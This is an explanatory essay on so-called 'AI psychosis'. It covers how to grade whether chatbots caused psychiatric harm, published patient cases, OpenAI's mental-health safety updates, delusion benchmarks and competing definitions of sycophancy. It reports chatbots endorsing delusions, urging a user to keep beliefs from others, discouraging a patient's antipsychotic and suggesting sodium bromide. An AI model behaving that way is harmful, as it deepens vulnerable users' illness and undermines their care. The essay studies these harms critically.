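One is the WHO-UMC system, which the World Health Organization developed with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. An assessor reads the whole case and chooses one of six categories. Two are for cases that can't be judged, either until more information arrives or at all. The other four depend on timing, on other explanations, and on what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug and started again:

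| Category | Timing | Other explanations | Stopping | Restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Neither disease nor other drugs can explain it | The response fits | The reaction returns, if a test was necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | The response is reasonable | Not required |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain it | Missing or unclear | Not required |
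| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible | Not required | Not required |

In a "certain" case, the harm must also be an objective and specific medical disorder or a recognised effect of the drug. Psychosis looks much the same whichever of its many causes produced it, so it would be very hard for any chatbot case to qualify.

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, replaces overall judgement with ten questions and a score. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury caused by drugs, gives the scoring instructions. A case gains 2 points if the reaction began after the first dose and loses 1 if it began before. It gains 1 if the reaction improved when the drug was stopped. It gains 2 if the reaction returned when the drug was restarted and loses 1 if it didn't. It gains 2 if doctors have ruled out other causes and loses 1 if another cause could have produced the reaction by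 itself. The other questions cover earlier reports, dose, previous reactions and objective evidence. A total of 9 or more is rated definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful.

Two of the questions have no real equivalent for a chatbot: whether the reaction returned when the patient took a placebo, and whether the patient's blood contained toxic levels of the drug.

LiverTox adds that "a risk or susceptibility factor is not an alternative cause." So a family history of bipolar disorder, which makes someone more vulnerable, does not lower the case's score, but a large dose of a drug that can trigger psychosis on its own lowers it by 1 point.

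Assessors don't always agree on whether a drug caused a harm. Mouton and colleagues had four experts judge 48 suspected drug reactions in South African hospitals, two for each case. Agreement between the experts (kappa) was 0.61 with the WHO-UMC system but only 0.27 with a newer flowchart designed to make the decision more explicit. LiverTox describes a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which agreement between two reviewers was only 0.17 with the Naranjo scale but 0.71 with a scale written specifically for the liver. A scale written for chatbots might therefore work better than a borrowed one, but someone would have to test it.

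### Grading the published reports

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe their 26-year-old patient who believed she could communicate with her dead brother. She was taking a prescribed stimulant. After a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call as a medical professional, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself. She stayed up another night pressing it for answers and telling it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. She was in hospital a few hours later.

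ChatGPT is a better candidate for the catalyst in the case of a Danish man in his twenties, which his psychiatrists described in August 2026. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs, and slept about eight hours a night according to his smartwatch. He had used ChatGPT for routine tasks until he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the next four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT endorsed these beliefs and urged him not to share them with people who didn't understand him. But he was also finishing his master's thesis, a close relative was dying, and both his parents had just been diagnosed with serious illnesses.

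In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties who took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept roughly five hours in six nights and talked at length to GPT-4o about his spiritual awakening. One reply read, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his mania.

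The youngest patient was a 13-year-old girl in London who had a cold, a slight fever, confusion and total insomnia, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians (Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*). Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had probably caught a virus, though extensive tests found no underlying physical illness, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. CDC's vaping definition would have required her doctors to rule out infection before confirming a case. About two months later she became depressed and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can cause mania without chatbot use.

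Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, report on a 41-year-old man who had been working longer and longer hours with AI tools and believed that "unseen forces" were targeting him because of it. He also used cannabis and anabolic steroids, and had a previous episode of drug-induced psychosis. All his delusions were about AI, but the subject of a delusion doesn't identify its cause. If AI contributed, it may have done so mainly because working with it kept him from sleeping.

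None of these reports gives a Naranjo score. Applying the scale to them produces roughly the following, with every question not shown scored as zero:

| Patient | Timing | Other causes | Seen by doctors | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 26 (Pierre and colleagues) | +2 | −1 | +1 | 2 | Possible |
| Danish man in his twenties | +2 | −1 to +2 | +1 | 2 to 5 | Possible or probable |
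| Man in his thirties (Shah and Morrin) | +2 | −1 | +1 | 2 | Possible |
| Girl of 13 (Aquilina) | +2 | −1 | +1 | 2 | Possible |
| Man of 41 (Caldwell and Ho) | 0 to +2 | −1 | +1 | 0 to 2 | Doubtful or possible |

### Stopping and restarting

None of these cases gets a point for improvement after the person stopped using the chatbot. The man in his thirties recovered under a care plan that included "no ChatGPT", but in the same weeks he was taking an antipsychotic, catching up on sleep and staying off psychedelics. The girl's parents confiscated her phone, but she too took an antipsychotic. The Danish man kept talking to ChatGPT in hospital while his symptoms seemed to ease. This isn't evidence against the chatbot, because he later admitted that he was still psychotic when he left and knew what to say to be discharged.

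The woman's relapse is an imperfect restart test because her return to ChatGPT was not the only change before it. She recovered in hospital, went back to ChatGPT, and three months later again believed that she was in contact with her brother. By then, her psychiatrist had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling by air. She was also using a different model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", whereas the Naranjo instructions call for a similar dose by the same route.

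Pierre and colleagues say the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which they take as some support for the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. The relapse therefore scores zero. A less careful assessor might give it 2 points, add 1 for earlier published reports, and reach a total of 5, which is rated "probable".

Restarting a patient's chatbot use to see whether psychosis returns would be unethical, so investigators will have to rely on accidental tests like this one. They would learn more from patients who return to heavy chatbot use while their sleep and medication stay the same.

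### The trouble with "no other cause"

The Danish man's grade depends on whether his doctors had ruled out other causes. His blood tests and neurological examination were normal, which might justify the full 2 points. But his final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms, and young adults have such episodes without using chatbots. No test can rule out that he would have had one anyway, so "possible" is easier to defend than "probable". His psychiatrists agree with him that the episode would not have happened without ChatGPT, but they acknowledge that they can't know.

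This is a serious weakness when we apply the scale to psychosis. A healthy student who uses ChatGPT every day could develop schizophrenia by coincidence. The illness began after the chatbot use (2 points), doctors can find no drug or infection to explain it (2 points), and they have seen the symptoms themselves (1 point). On the scale, a total of 5 means the chatbot "probably" caused the illness. Many of the 320,000 expected cases could get the same grade. An assessor can avoid this by always treating a spontaneous first episode as an alternative cause, but then almost no chatbot case could rise above "possible".

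Timing is also less informative than its 2 points suggest. The man in his thirties had used AI at home and at work for several years without trouble, so the timing of his illness suggests a link only if the exposure is defined as the long conversations about his awakening. By then he had already taken the drugs.

Causation is easier to judge for more specific outcomes. In the emergency department, the man in his thirties turned down an antipsychotic and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging him from taking it. The chatbot's part in that refusal is much clearer than its part in his mania. But he refused the same drug weeks later, when he was well enough to decide for himself, so he might have refused it the first time without the chatbot's advice. Pierre and colleagues also mention a man who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide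 at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide is a known poison that a laboratory can measure, so the only remaining question is whether he would have taken it without the suggestion.

### What chat logs can and can't show

A log can show the order of events and who introduced an idea. The woman was already looking for a digital version of her brother when she opened the conversation, so ChatGPT didn't give her the idea. But the log also shows how ChatGPT responded as she became more convinced. Pierre and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in her delusions.

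Logs can also change a diagnosis. The Danish man mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but nobody followed it up. Months later his psychiatrist read the full logs, saw how grandiose his beliefs had been, and settled on mania instead of another psychotic disorder. The patient had contacted a journalist after reading a newspaper article about delusions linked to chatbots. Without that article, his records would probably have contained little more about ChatGPT than a passing mention.

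Even a complete log can't show what would have happened in a different conversation, or without one. It leaves out most of what happens away from the screen, such as drug use and lost sleep. Logs may also be incomplete. Shah and Morrin found no sign that their patient had asked ChatGPT to be so supportive, but they point out that he could have done so in a separate chat they didn't have.

The patient later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested he speak to a doctor or other healthcare professional. Researchers could do this systematically by replaying parts of a chat log to several chatbots. If most replied more safely, that would show the original reply was avoidable, but the user might still have become ill even with a safer reply.

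### Does asking for proof favour the companies?

If regulators count only harms that a chatbot certainly caused, they may count almost none. The people most at risk usually have other problems, which a company can point to as the real cause. Companies also hold much of the evidence about who used their products and how, so a strict standard of proof would reward them for keeping it private, and more people could be harmed in the meantime.

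Pierre and colleagues suggested that users could protect themselves through better sleep, "digital detoxes" and a better understanding of AI, though they also called for regulation and safer products. In *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University, objected to the emphasis on what users understand. Jutla also said, in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause of the woman's psychosis. These positions are consistent, because a company can be responsible for a product that adds to a danger even if the customer was already vulnerable.

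Drug safety monitors avoid much of the delay by collecting suspected reactions first and judging causation afterwards. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a safety signal, a possible side effect that deserves attention, usually takes more than one report. Assessors then consider the reports together using the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list that includes how strong an association is, whether different investigators find it, and whether larger doses have larger effects.

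A count of chatbot harms could work the same way. A register would include associated cases and record a separate grade for causation, which assessors could revise as evidence arrived. Regulators could act on some problems without waiting for a high grade. Shah and Morrin's transcript is reason enough to stop a chatbot from advising psychotic patients against their medication, whatever caused the mania. A court deciding whether a company should pay compensation for an illness would need much better evidence that the chatbot caused it.

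The weakness of this approach is that people will quote the number of associated cases and leave out the grades. We should expect many coincidences, so admitting cases to the register on timing alone could produce a huge and almost meaningless total. Requiring some record of participation would keep the total manageable, but it would miss people whose logs nobody has read.

### Studies that could test causation

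Shah and Morrin call for population-based studies that follow people over time. In a **cohort study**, researchers would record how much a large group of people use chatbots and then see who develops psychosis. New cases are so rare that the group would have to be very large. Among 100,000 heavy users, we would expect about 27 new cases a year, or 53 if heavy use doubled the risk. Detecting a 10% increase in risk would take several million heavy users and several million other people for comparison.

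A case-control study needs fewer people. Researchers would compare patients in their first episode with similar people who are well, and check whether the patients had used chatbots more in the preceding months. They should use account records where they can, because someone who has just been ill will search their memory harder for an explanation than someone who is well.

Both designs have trouble with reverse causation. Psychosis often develops gradually, and early symptoms such as suspicion and sleeplessness may lead a person to use a chatbot more. Heavy use would then come before the diagnosis without causing the illness. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring chatbot use well before the first symptoms, though these are hard to date. They could also compare each patient's use shortly before the illness with the same patient's use a year earlier. This controls for fixed differences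 between people, such as family history, but a patient's use could still have risen because they were already becoming ill.

Natural experiments avoid some of these problems. When a company changes its chatbot on a particular date, the change affects users whether or not they are becoming ill. If a more flattering model reached some countries weeks before others, researchers could check whether psychiatric admissions rose in the same order. Hospitals would need to have recorded cases the same way throughout, and the effect would have to be large enough to detect among all the admissions unrelated to chatbots.

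**Randomised trials** would give the strongest evidence. Nobody could ethically assign people to a chatbot that endorses delusions, but a company introducing a new safeguard could give it to a random half of its users first and, with users' consent, compare the two groups' later medical records. A hospital could run a much smaller trial with patients leaving after a psychotic episode. It would offer a random half of them a plan to limit their chatbot use, similar to the "no ChatGPT" plan, and compare relapse rates between the two halves. Relapse is far more common than a first episode, so a few hundred patients might be enough to detect a large effect. The hospital trial would not show whether a chatbot can make a healthy person ill, because all the patients would already have been psychotic.

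## How do labels affect which harms get fixed?

AI companies can change a chatbot before anyone knows whether it has made people ill. To do so, they have to name a harm, describe what a bad reply looks like, and test the model for such replies. Companies don't test for a harm that nobody has named, so an update could reduce or worsen that harm without anyone noticing.

### From label to fix at OpenAI

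OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5, a well-documented example, focused on the same three areas as the company's weekly estimates: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI says it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. Depression is common too, but the company thought its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases.

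For each area, OpenAI wrote a taxonomy that described the relevant conversations and the replies it wanted, and asked outside clinicians to review the definitions. It then trained the model to give those replies and measured the results in three ways. Automated tests scored replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations per area. OpenAI also estimated how often replies to real users failed to follow the taxonomy, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones.

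| Area | Test score, August to October | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in real traffic | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5, so their column isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, replies about psychosis and mania improved greatly on the automated test but improved the least of any category in the clinicians' ratings. If a company uses the same taxonomy to train and grade a model, the model's score may rise faster than psychiatrists' opinion of its replies.

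Clinicians also disagreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable, giving the same answer 71% to 77% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, that would be a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half of the replies were undesirable, and 0.09 to 0.28 if only a fifth were. A score of 92% therefore means that replies usually satisfy OpenAI's taxonomy, but some psychiatrists would reject replies that pass.

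According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, around cases its existing models were getting wrong. The low starting scores therefore don't mean that ChatGPT had been mishandling 73% of conversations about psychosis. A new model could score higher on such a test partly because it fails on different conversations from the ones tested.

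Scores for most harms outside the three areas improved much less. The score for threatening harassment rose from 65% to 71%, and the score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. Scores on the new tests had more room to improve, but the pattern is what we would expect if engineers mainly fix the harms they have just defined.

### What the scores leave out

These results are good evidence that the new model's replies follow OpenAI's taxonomies more often. They don't show that fewer users became ill, because the tests score only the replies and nobody tracked what happened to the users. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model tells them that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and offers a crisis line. The reply would get the same score whether the user felt better, ignored the advice or opened a different chatbot.

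The scores also don't cover harms that the taxonomies leave out. Suppose someone with anorexia asks for smaller and smaller meal plans. If none of the three taxonomies covers this, the 92% would be the same whether the model's meal plans were sensible or dangerous. OpenAI may have other rules for such requests, but these scores don't show whether those rules work.

A company can also use one definition to fix a harm and another to count it. The mental health test includes users with isolated delusions, but OpenAI's weekly estimate may leave them out, so they could benefit from the update without being counted.

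OpenAI's next major update in this area, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), focused more narrowly on suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT can now use short notes about earlier warning signs, even from separate conversations. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The announcement gives no results for delusions or emotional reliance. OpenAI had promised to keep testing both before each release, so it hasn't necessarily neglected them, but users with those problems may benefit less from the new notes.

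### Four ways to test for delusional conversations

Outside researchers also have to decide what counts as a bad reply. Psychosis-bench (Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a chatbot confirms a delusion, helps with a harmful request or suggests getting help. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) checks for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient and discouraging self-harm.

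*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) studies "AI-associated delusions" and scores four risky behaviours, such as adding new details to a delusion, and four protective ones. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers much more than delusions. It looks for conversations in which replies would help most people but reinforce a particular user's illness, and scores them on 13 types of risk.

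| | Psychosis-bench | DelusionEval | Nicholls and colleagues | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 16 scripted scenarios | Chat logs from 18 real people | One fictional user, played by a researcher | 30 profiles, played by Claude |
| Conversation | 12 turns | Up to 20 messages in the main test | 0, 50 or 116 earlier turns | Up to 10 turns |
| Scored by | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.1 | People | Claude; clinicians checked a sample |
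| Models | 8 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| Lowest risk | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4 Mini, for delusional replies | GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Highest risk | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.20, for delusional replies | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o | Grok 4 |

Psychosis-bench covers less than the broad definition of AI psychosis in its paper, because all 16 scenarios involve delusions that are erotic, grandiose or referential (believing that ordinary events carry a personal message). The models averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 for challenging the delusion to 2 for endorsing it. They suggested getting help in 37% of the turns where it would have been appropriate, and never suggested it in 51 of 128 conversations.

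The models suggested help more often when the danger was suicide or self-harm than when it was isolation, financial ruin or damage to property. Companies have worked on suicide risk for years, so this may be another case of named harms getting fixed first. But there were only 16 scenarios, so the difference could come from how the researchers wrote them.

Moore and colleagues replay real conversations. They give a model the original log up to one of the user's messages, score its reply, and then return to the original log for the next message, so a good reply never changes the conversation. A model that would have challenged the user at the third message still has to answer the twentieth as if it had gone along with everything.

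The team chose conversations that contained harmful replies, which made the original chatbots look especially bad. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, and 86% showed the delusional behaviours the team was looking for. When the team ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the figure fell to 50%. Part of the gap may come from instructions or memory that the original chats had and the rerun lacked. The rest suggests that any test built from known failures, including OpenAI's, can make the original model look worse than it is.

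Nicholls and colleagues tested models with different amounts of earlier conversation from a fictional user, Lee, who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-4o's average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 instead intervened more as Lee's beliefs became more extreme. Moore and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of replies, and in 41% after they added 350 earlier messages. Lee's conversation escalates in an obvious way, whereas hundreds of messages from a real chat may contain few clear warnings, so a model might recognise the danger in Lee's case but miss it in a real chat.

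*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises Nicholls and colleagues for testing few models, using a loosely controlled script and leaving out delusions about AI itself. The first two criticisms are fair, but the third is hard to accept. In the full conversation, the chatbot takes the name "Anima" and claims to be conscious, and one of the test prompts is designed to get the model to agree that it and Lee are the only conscious minds.

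Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 810 conversations with simulated users. The chatbots' replies were most concerning when the user had psychosis or mania, and least concerning when the user had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Replies were also worse when users wanted to depend on the chatbot or to glorify their distress. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and the next best model, GPT-5, averaged 3.02.

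Because Claude had also played the users and judged the replies, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02. But GPT-5's score came from the test run by Claude, so the two scores come from different judges.

### Do the rankings agree?

The four tests roughly agree on which models are riskier. Recent Claude and GPT models did well in all of them, and a Grok model had the highest risk score in each of the three tests that included one. Claude came first in Psychosis-bench and in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, but GPT-5.4 Mini had the fewest delusional replies in DelusionEval. The teams tested different versions of the models, so we can't tell how much of this difference in ranking comes from their definitions.

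DelusionEval shows the effect of definitions more clearly, because the same models take the same test and only the behaviour changes:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Uses metaphysical themes | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 51.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 80.6% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 85.3% | 37.4% |

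Of these five, Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, is the best at avoiding metaphysical themes and by far the worst at discouraging self-harm. It also has the lowest overall sycophancy score of all the models tested. A chatbot that gave bland replies to everything would show much the same pattern. Grok endorses delusions most often but discourages self-harm more often than GPT-4o.

A developer could also reach opposite conclusions about GPT-5.4, depending on what counts as delusional behaviour. There seems to be little left to fix if only endorsing a delusion counts, because the model almost never does that. But Moore and colleagues also count metaphysical themes, and by that definition, two in five of its replies have a problem.

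Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that a leaderboard is misleading unless it shows which users a model fails, what those users wanted and when in the conversation the failure happened. I think it should also show which product they were using. All four teams tested models through the interfaces that software developers use, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the apps people actually talk to. Companies have also since replaced many of the models the teams tested.

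### What counts as sycophancy?

Researchers often blame sycophancy when chatbots reinforce delusions, and companies say they are reducing it. But they don't agree on what it is. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours into eight types. A model can defer, openly or subtly, to a user's factual claims, opinions, abilities or emotions. Of these papers, 44 covered open agreement with a factual error and only one covered subtle deference to a user's abilities.

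Some definitions exclude behaviour that others include. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studies only active affirmation of the user's views. A chatbot that let a false belief pass without comment would not count as sycophantic under that definition, but its silence would fit one of Ye and colleagues' subtle types.

These differences can reverse the results. SycEval, which tests whether a model changes its answer when the user objects, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model. ELEPHANT, which tests whether a model flatters people who ask for personal advice or accepts their version of events too readily, ranked Gemini as the least. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different behaviors. Similarly, OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but the model still did poorly on ELEPHANT.

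Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. Although 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the experts disagreed about which of 24 behaviours counted as sycophantic. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 106. A company that consulted one or two experts could therefore end up with an unusual definition.

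A California bill, SB 1119, as amended in March 2026, defines excessive sycophancy as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". The definition describes the harm well, but a developer can't use it to identify which replies cause that harm.

For delusions, the most important distinction is between praising a person and agreeing with their beliefs. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately and found that it didn't consistently accompany risky behaviour. GPT-4o scored 1.00 out of 3 for praise but 2.13 for accepting delusions as true. A company could train a model to stop praising users and still leave it agreeing with a user who believes they live in a simulation.

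Replies that look alike may need different fixes. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three types of sycophancy. A classifier that saw only the text identified the type correctly 57.8% of the time, but the types were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. If the types have different mechanisms, training that removes one may leave the others in place.

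Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, complained that researchers weren't checking whether people perceive these replies as sycophantic. Researchers have since begun to check. Ye and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which users' perceptions fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

### How one definition can change the priorities

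Suppose a company reviews a week of conversations and finds three kinds of harm. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Harm | Users, broad definition of "AI psychosis" | Users, narrow definition | Users admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis" | 900 | 200 | 20 |
| Emotional dependence | 500 | 500 | 5 |
| Worsened eating disorder | 300 | 300 | 9 |

The broad definition of "AI psychosis" includes anyone who talks about conscious machines or a spiritual awakening, while the narrow one requires a fixed false belief. When the company switches to the narrow definition, "AI psychosis" goes from having the highest count to the lowest. If the company divides its safety budget in proportion to the counts, the share for "AI psychosis" falls from 53% to 20% and the share for dependence rises from 29% to 50%, although nobody's health has changed.

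Ranking the harms by hospital admissions would avoid this. If none of the 700 users who no longer count went to hospital, "AI psychosis" has 20 admissions under either definition and stays in first place. But admissions are a poor measure of dependence, because someone can lose most of their friends to it without going to hospital.

### The costs of loose and tight definitions

A loose definition leads to needless interventions. In DelusionEval, models refused to go along with the user in 18% of replies in conversations selected for metaphysical themes, compared with 5% overall. Those users had reported harm, so many of the refusals may have been sensible. But if a developer trained a model to avoid metaphysical themes with everyone, people with ordinary religious or philosophical questions would get refusals too.

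The problem can be worse when the target is a style of writing. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a "DelusionScore", which estimates how closely a text resembles posts from Reddit forums related to delusions. When two people labelled 100 of the posts, their labels matched the forum-based ones 80% of the time. That may be good enough for studying trends, but a chatbot that responded more cautiously whenever this score rose would sometimes be reacting to a person's vocabulary rather than to a delusion.

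Interventions can also be unpleasant for people who need them. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 responded safely to distressed, delusional users but was more dismissive than GPT-5.5. Someone who feels dismissed may switch to a chatbot that agrees with them.

Loose definitions also draw effort away from the most serious harms. If "AI psychosis" includes loneliness, strange theories and mania, engineers may spend months on the most common complaints, and the total number of cases may fall while the most dangerous conversations continue.

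Narrow definitions miss some harms. Three of the four tests focus on delusions and none focuses on eating disorders, yet 45% of the reports to the Human Line Project did not clearly describe a delusion. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that tests for overtly harmful replies can miss a chatbot that gradually encourages avoidance or dependence, because each reply may seem kind.

Defining harms separately can also hide failures that appear when the harms occur together. *Lost in Delusion* compared conversations with and without delusions in which users became equally distressed. Models detected the distress about equally well in both, but some smaller open-source models largely stopped intervening when the user was delusional. A suicide test without delusional users would not have shown this.

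Fixing a harm that has a label may worsen one that doesn't. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that making a chatbot more empathetic could reduce overtly harmful replies but increase dependence. A company that tests only for overtly harmful replies would see the improvement and miss any increase in dependence.

I think tight definitions are more dangerous than loose ones while companies are deciding what to test. Users complain about needless warnings, and a company can measure the annoyance, as OpenAI did when it checked that its safety notes didn't make ordinary conversations worse. But a company has no score for a harm that nobody has defined. Drastic responses need a much tighter rule, because refusing to continue the conversation or contacting a relative could do real damage, whereas suggesting a break does little harm if the user is well.

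### Did a sensational label help?

Defenders of the name "AI psychosis" can argue that it led to action. A careful phrase such as "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation" would probably not have reached the front pages. According to Moore and colleagues, the US Congress held five hearings in 2025 that covered chatbots' risks to mental health, and attorneys general from 42 states sent the December letter demanding safeguards against "delusional outputs". OpenAI made psychosis one of its three priorities.

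The order of events supports only part of this argument. OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, before the best-known press stories about chatbot delusions appeared in May and June. It released the GPT-5 update on 3 October, two months before the states' letter, so the letter can't have prompted it. The press coverage might have prompted the update, but so might the August lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide, which didn't depend on the label.

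A harm evidently does not need a dramatic label to get fixed. Emotional reliance has no equally famous name, but OpenAI gave it a taxonomy and a test in the same update and reported its largest improvement in real traffic in that category.

The states' wording suggests that a plainer label can work too. "Delusional outputs" describes what the chatbot writes, which a company can test and change, whereas "AI psychosis" describes an illness in the user. The more dramatic name probably brought attention to delusions sooner, though I doubt it was decisive. Once engineers and regulators were paying attention, they needed a more precise description of what to fix.

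## What would a workable case definition look like?

Clinicians need a precise definition of a case to count the people chatbots have harmed. As of early December 2026, no professional body seems to have published one for any chatbot-linked harm, though several groups have suggested how to write one.

### What people have proposed so far

Au Yeung and colleagues recommend a Delphi process. Experts on a panel answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the others answered, and answer a revised version, repeating this until they agree. Anonymity makes it harder for senior or forceful members to dominate. The method's main weakness is that "consensus" has no standard meaning. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* cites a review in which most Delphi studies had no formal criterion for consensus, yet most of them declared consensus. A panel on chatbot harms should therefore decide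 before the first round what share of votes counts as consensus, perhaps 75%.

Au Yeung and colleagues would include psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have been through such an episode in developing the definition. Thomson's thesis, *Using the Delphi method in psychosis research with experts by experience* (2026), provides a precedent with its consensus definition of relapse.

Nobody appears to have announced a Delphi study or a clinical registry for AI-associated delusions, although one could be under way. In related work, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford are studying patients' chat logs, according to López González. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that a new group, the AI Psychological Research Coalition, met in October 2026 and agreed on seven research areas, including mental illness and dependency, and on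 plans for shared research infrastructure. It also says that a World Health Organization workshop recommended tracking emotional dependence over the long term. To do that consistently, researchers would need to agree on a definition of dependence.

Other proposals concern how to report harms. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where health professionals, users and relatives could report adverse events. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* notes that even clinical trials of digital mental health tools have no consensus framework for identifying and reporting adverse events. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template for AI incidents in general and describe an earlier one that covers the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the context. Those headings would suit a chatbot case,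 but an editor would still need a rule for deciding whether someone's belief was a delusion.

Much of the evidence would come from the "technological history" that Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists to take. A clinician would ask about hours of use, lost sleep, which chatbots the patient uses, whether they type or talk, and whether they have given the chatbot a name. The clinician would also ask whether its answers have changed an important belief or decision, and what happens when the patient takes a break from it. Shah and Morrin suggest a shorter set of questions about which models the patient uses, why and how often, and how this affects their work and relationships. A busy emergency department might only have time for the shorter set.

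### How vaccine researchers grade their evidence

The Brighton Collaboration, an international network of vaccine safety experts, has worked on a similar problem since 2001. People fall ill after vaccination for many reasons, and most suspected reactions have no definitive test. Researchers also used to define reactions inconsistently. Brighton's volunteers found nine temperature cut-offs for fever in 120 vaccine safety studies. Inconsistent definitions can greatly change a count. In 2003, Colorado and Nebraska included feverish illness in their definitions of West Nile disease and reported 2,947 and 1,942 cases, while Kansas left it out and reported 91.

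For each reaction, a working group of 5 to 20 people reviews the research and drafts a definition. Another 20 to 40 specialists typically comment on the draft. By August 2026, Brighton Collaboration's *Case Definitions* listed 77 items, including supporting charts and guides. One defines anosmia, a loss of smell, which only the patient experiences.

A Brighton definition has several levels of certainty. Level 1 requires the best evidence, and the lower levels accept weaker evidence and so catch more cases. For seizures in newborn babies, for example, the best evidence is a conventional EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity (Pellegrin, Munoz and colleagues, 2019, *Neonatal seizures*). A simplified EEG that also shows the live signal typically detects 76% of seizures. Watching the baby is even less reliable, because most seizures in newborns have no visible signs and staff often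 disagree about the movements they see. The levels let a hospital without an EEG machine still report a seizure, and a researcher who needs more certainty can leave that report out. Reports with too little information for any level go into a separate category, so nobody has to discard them or guess.

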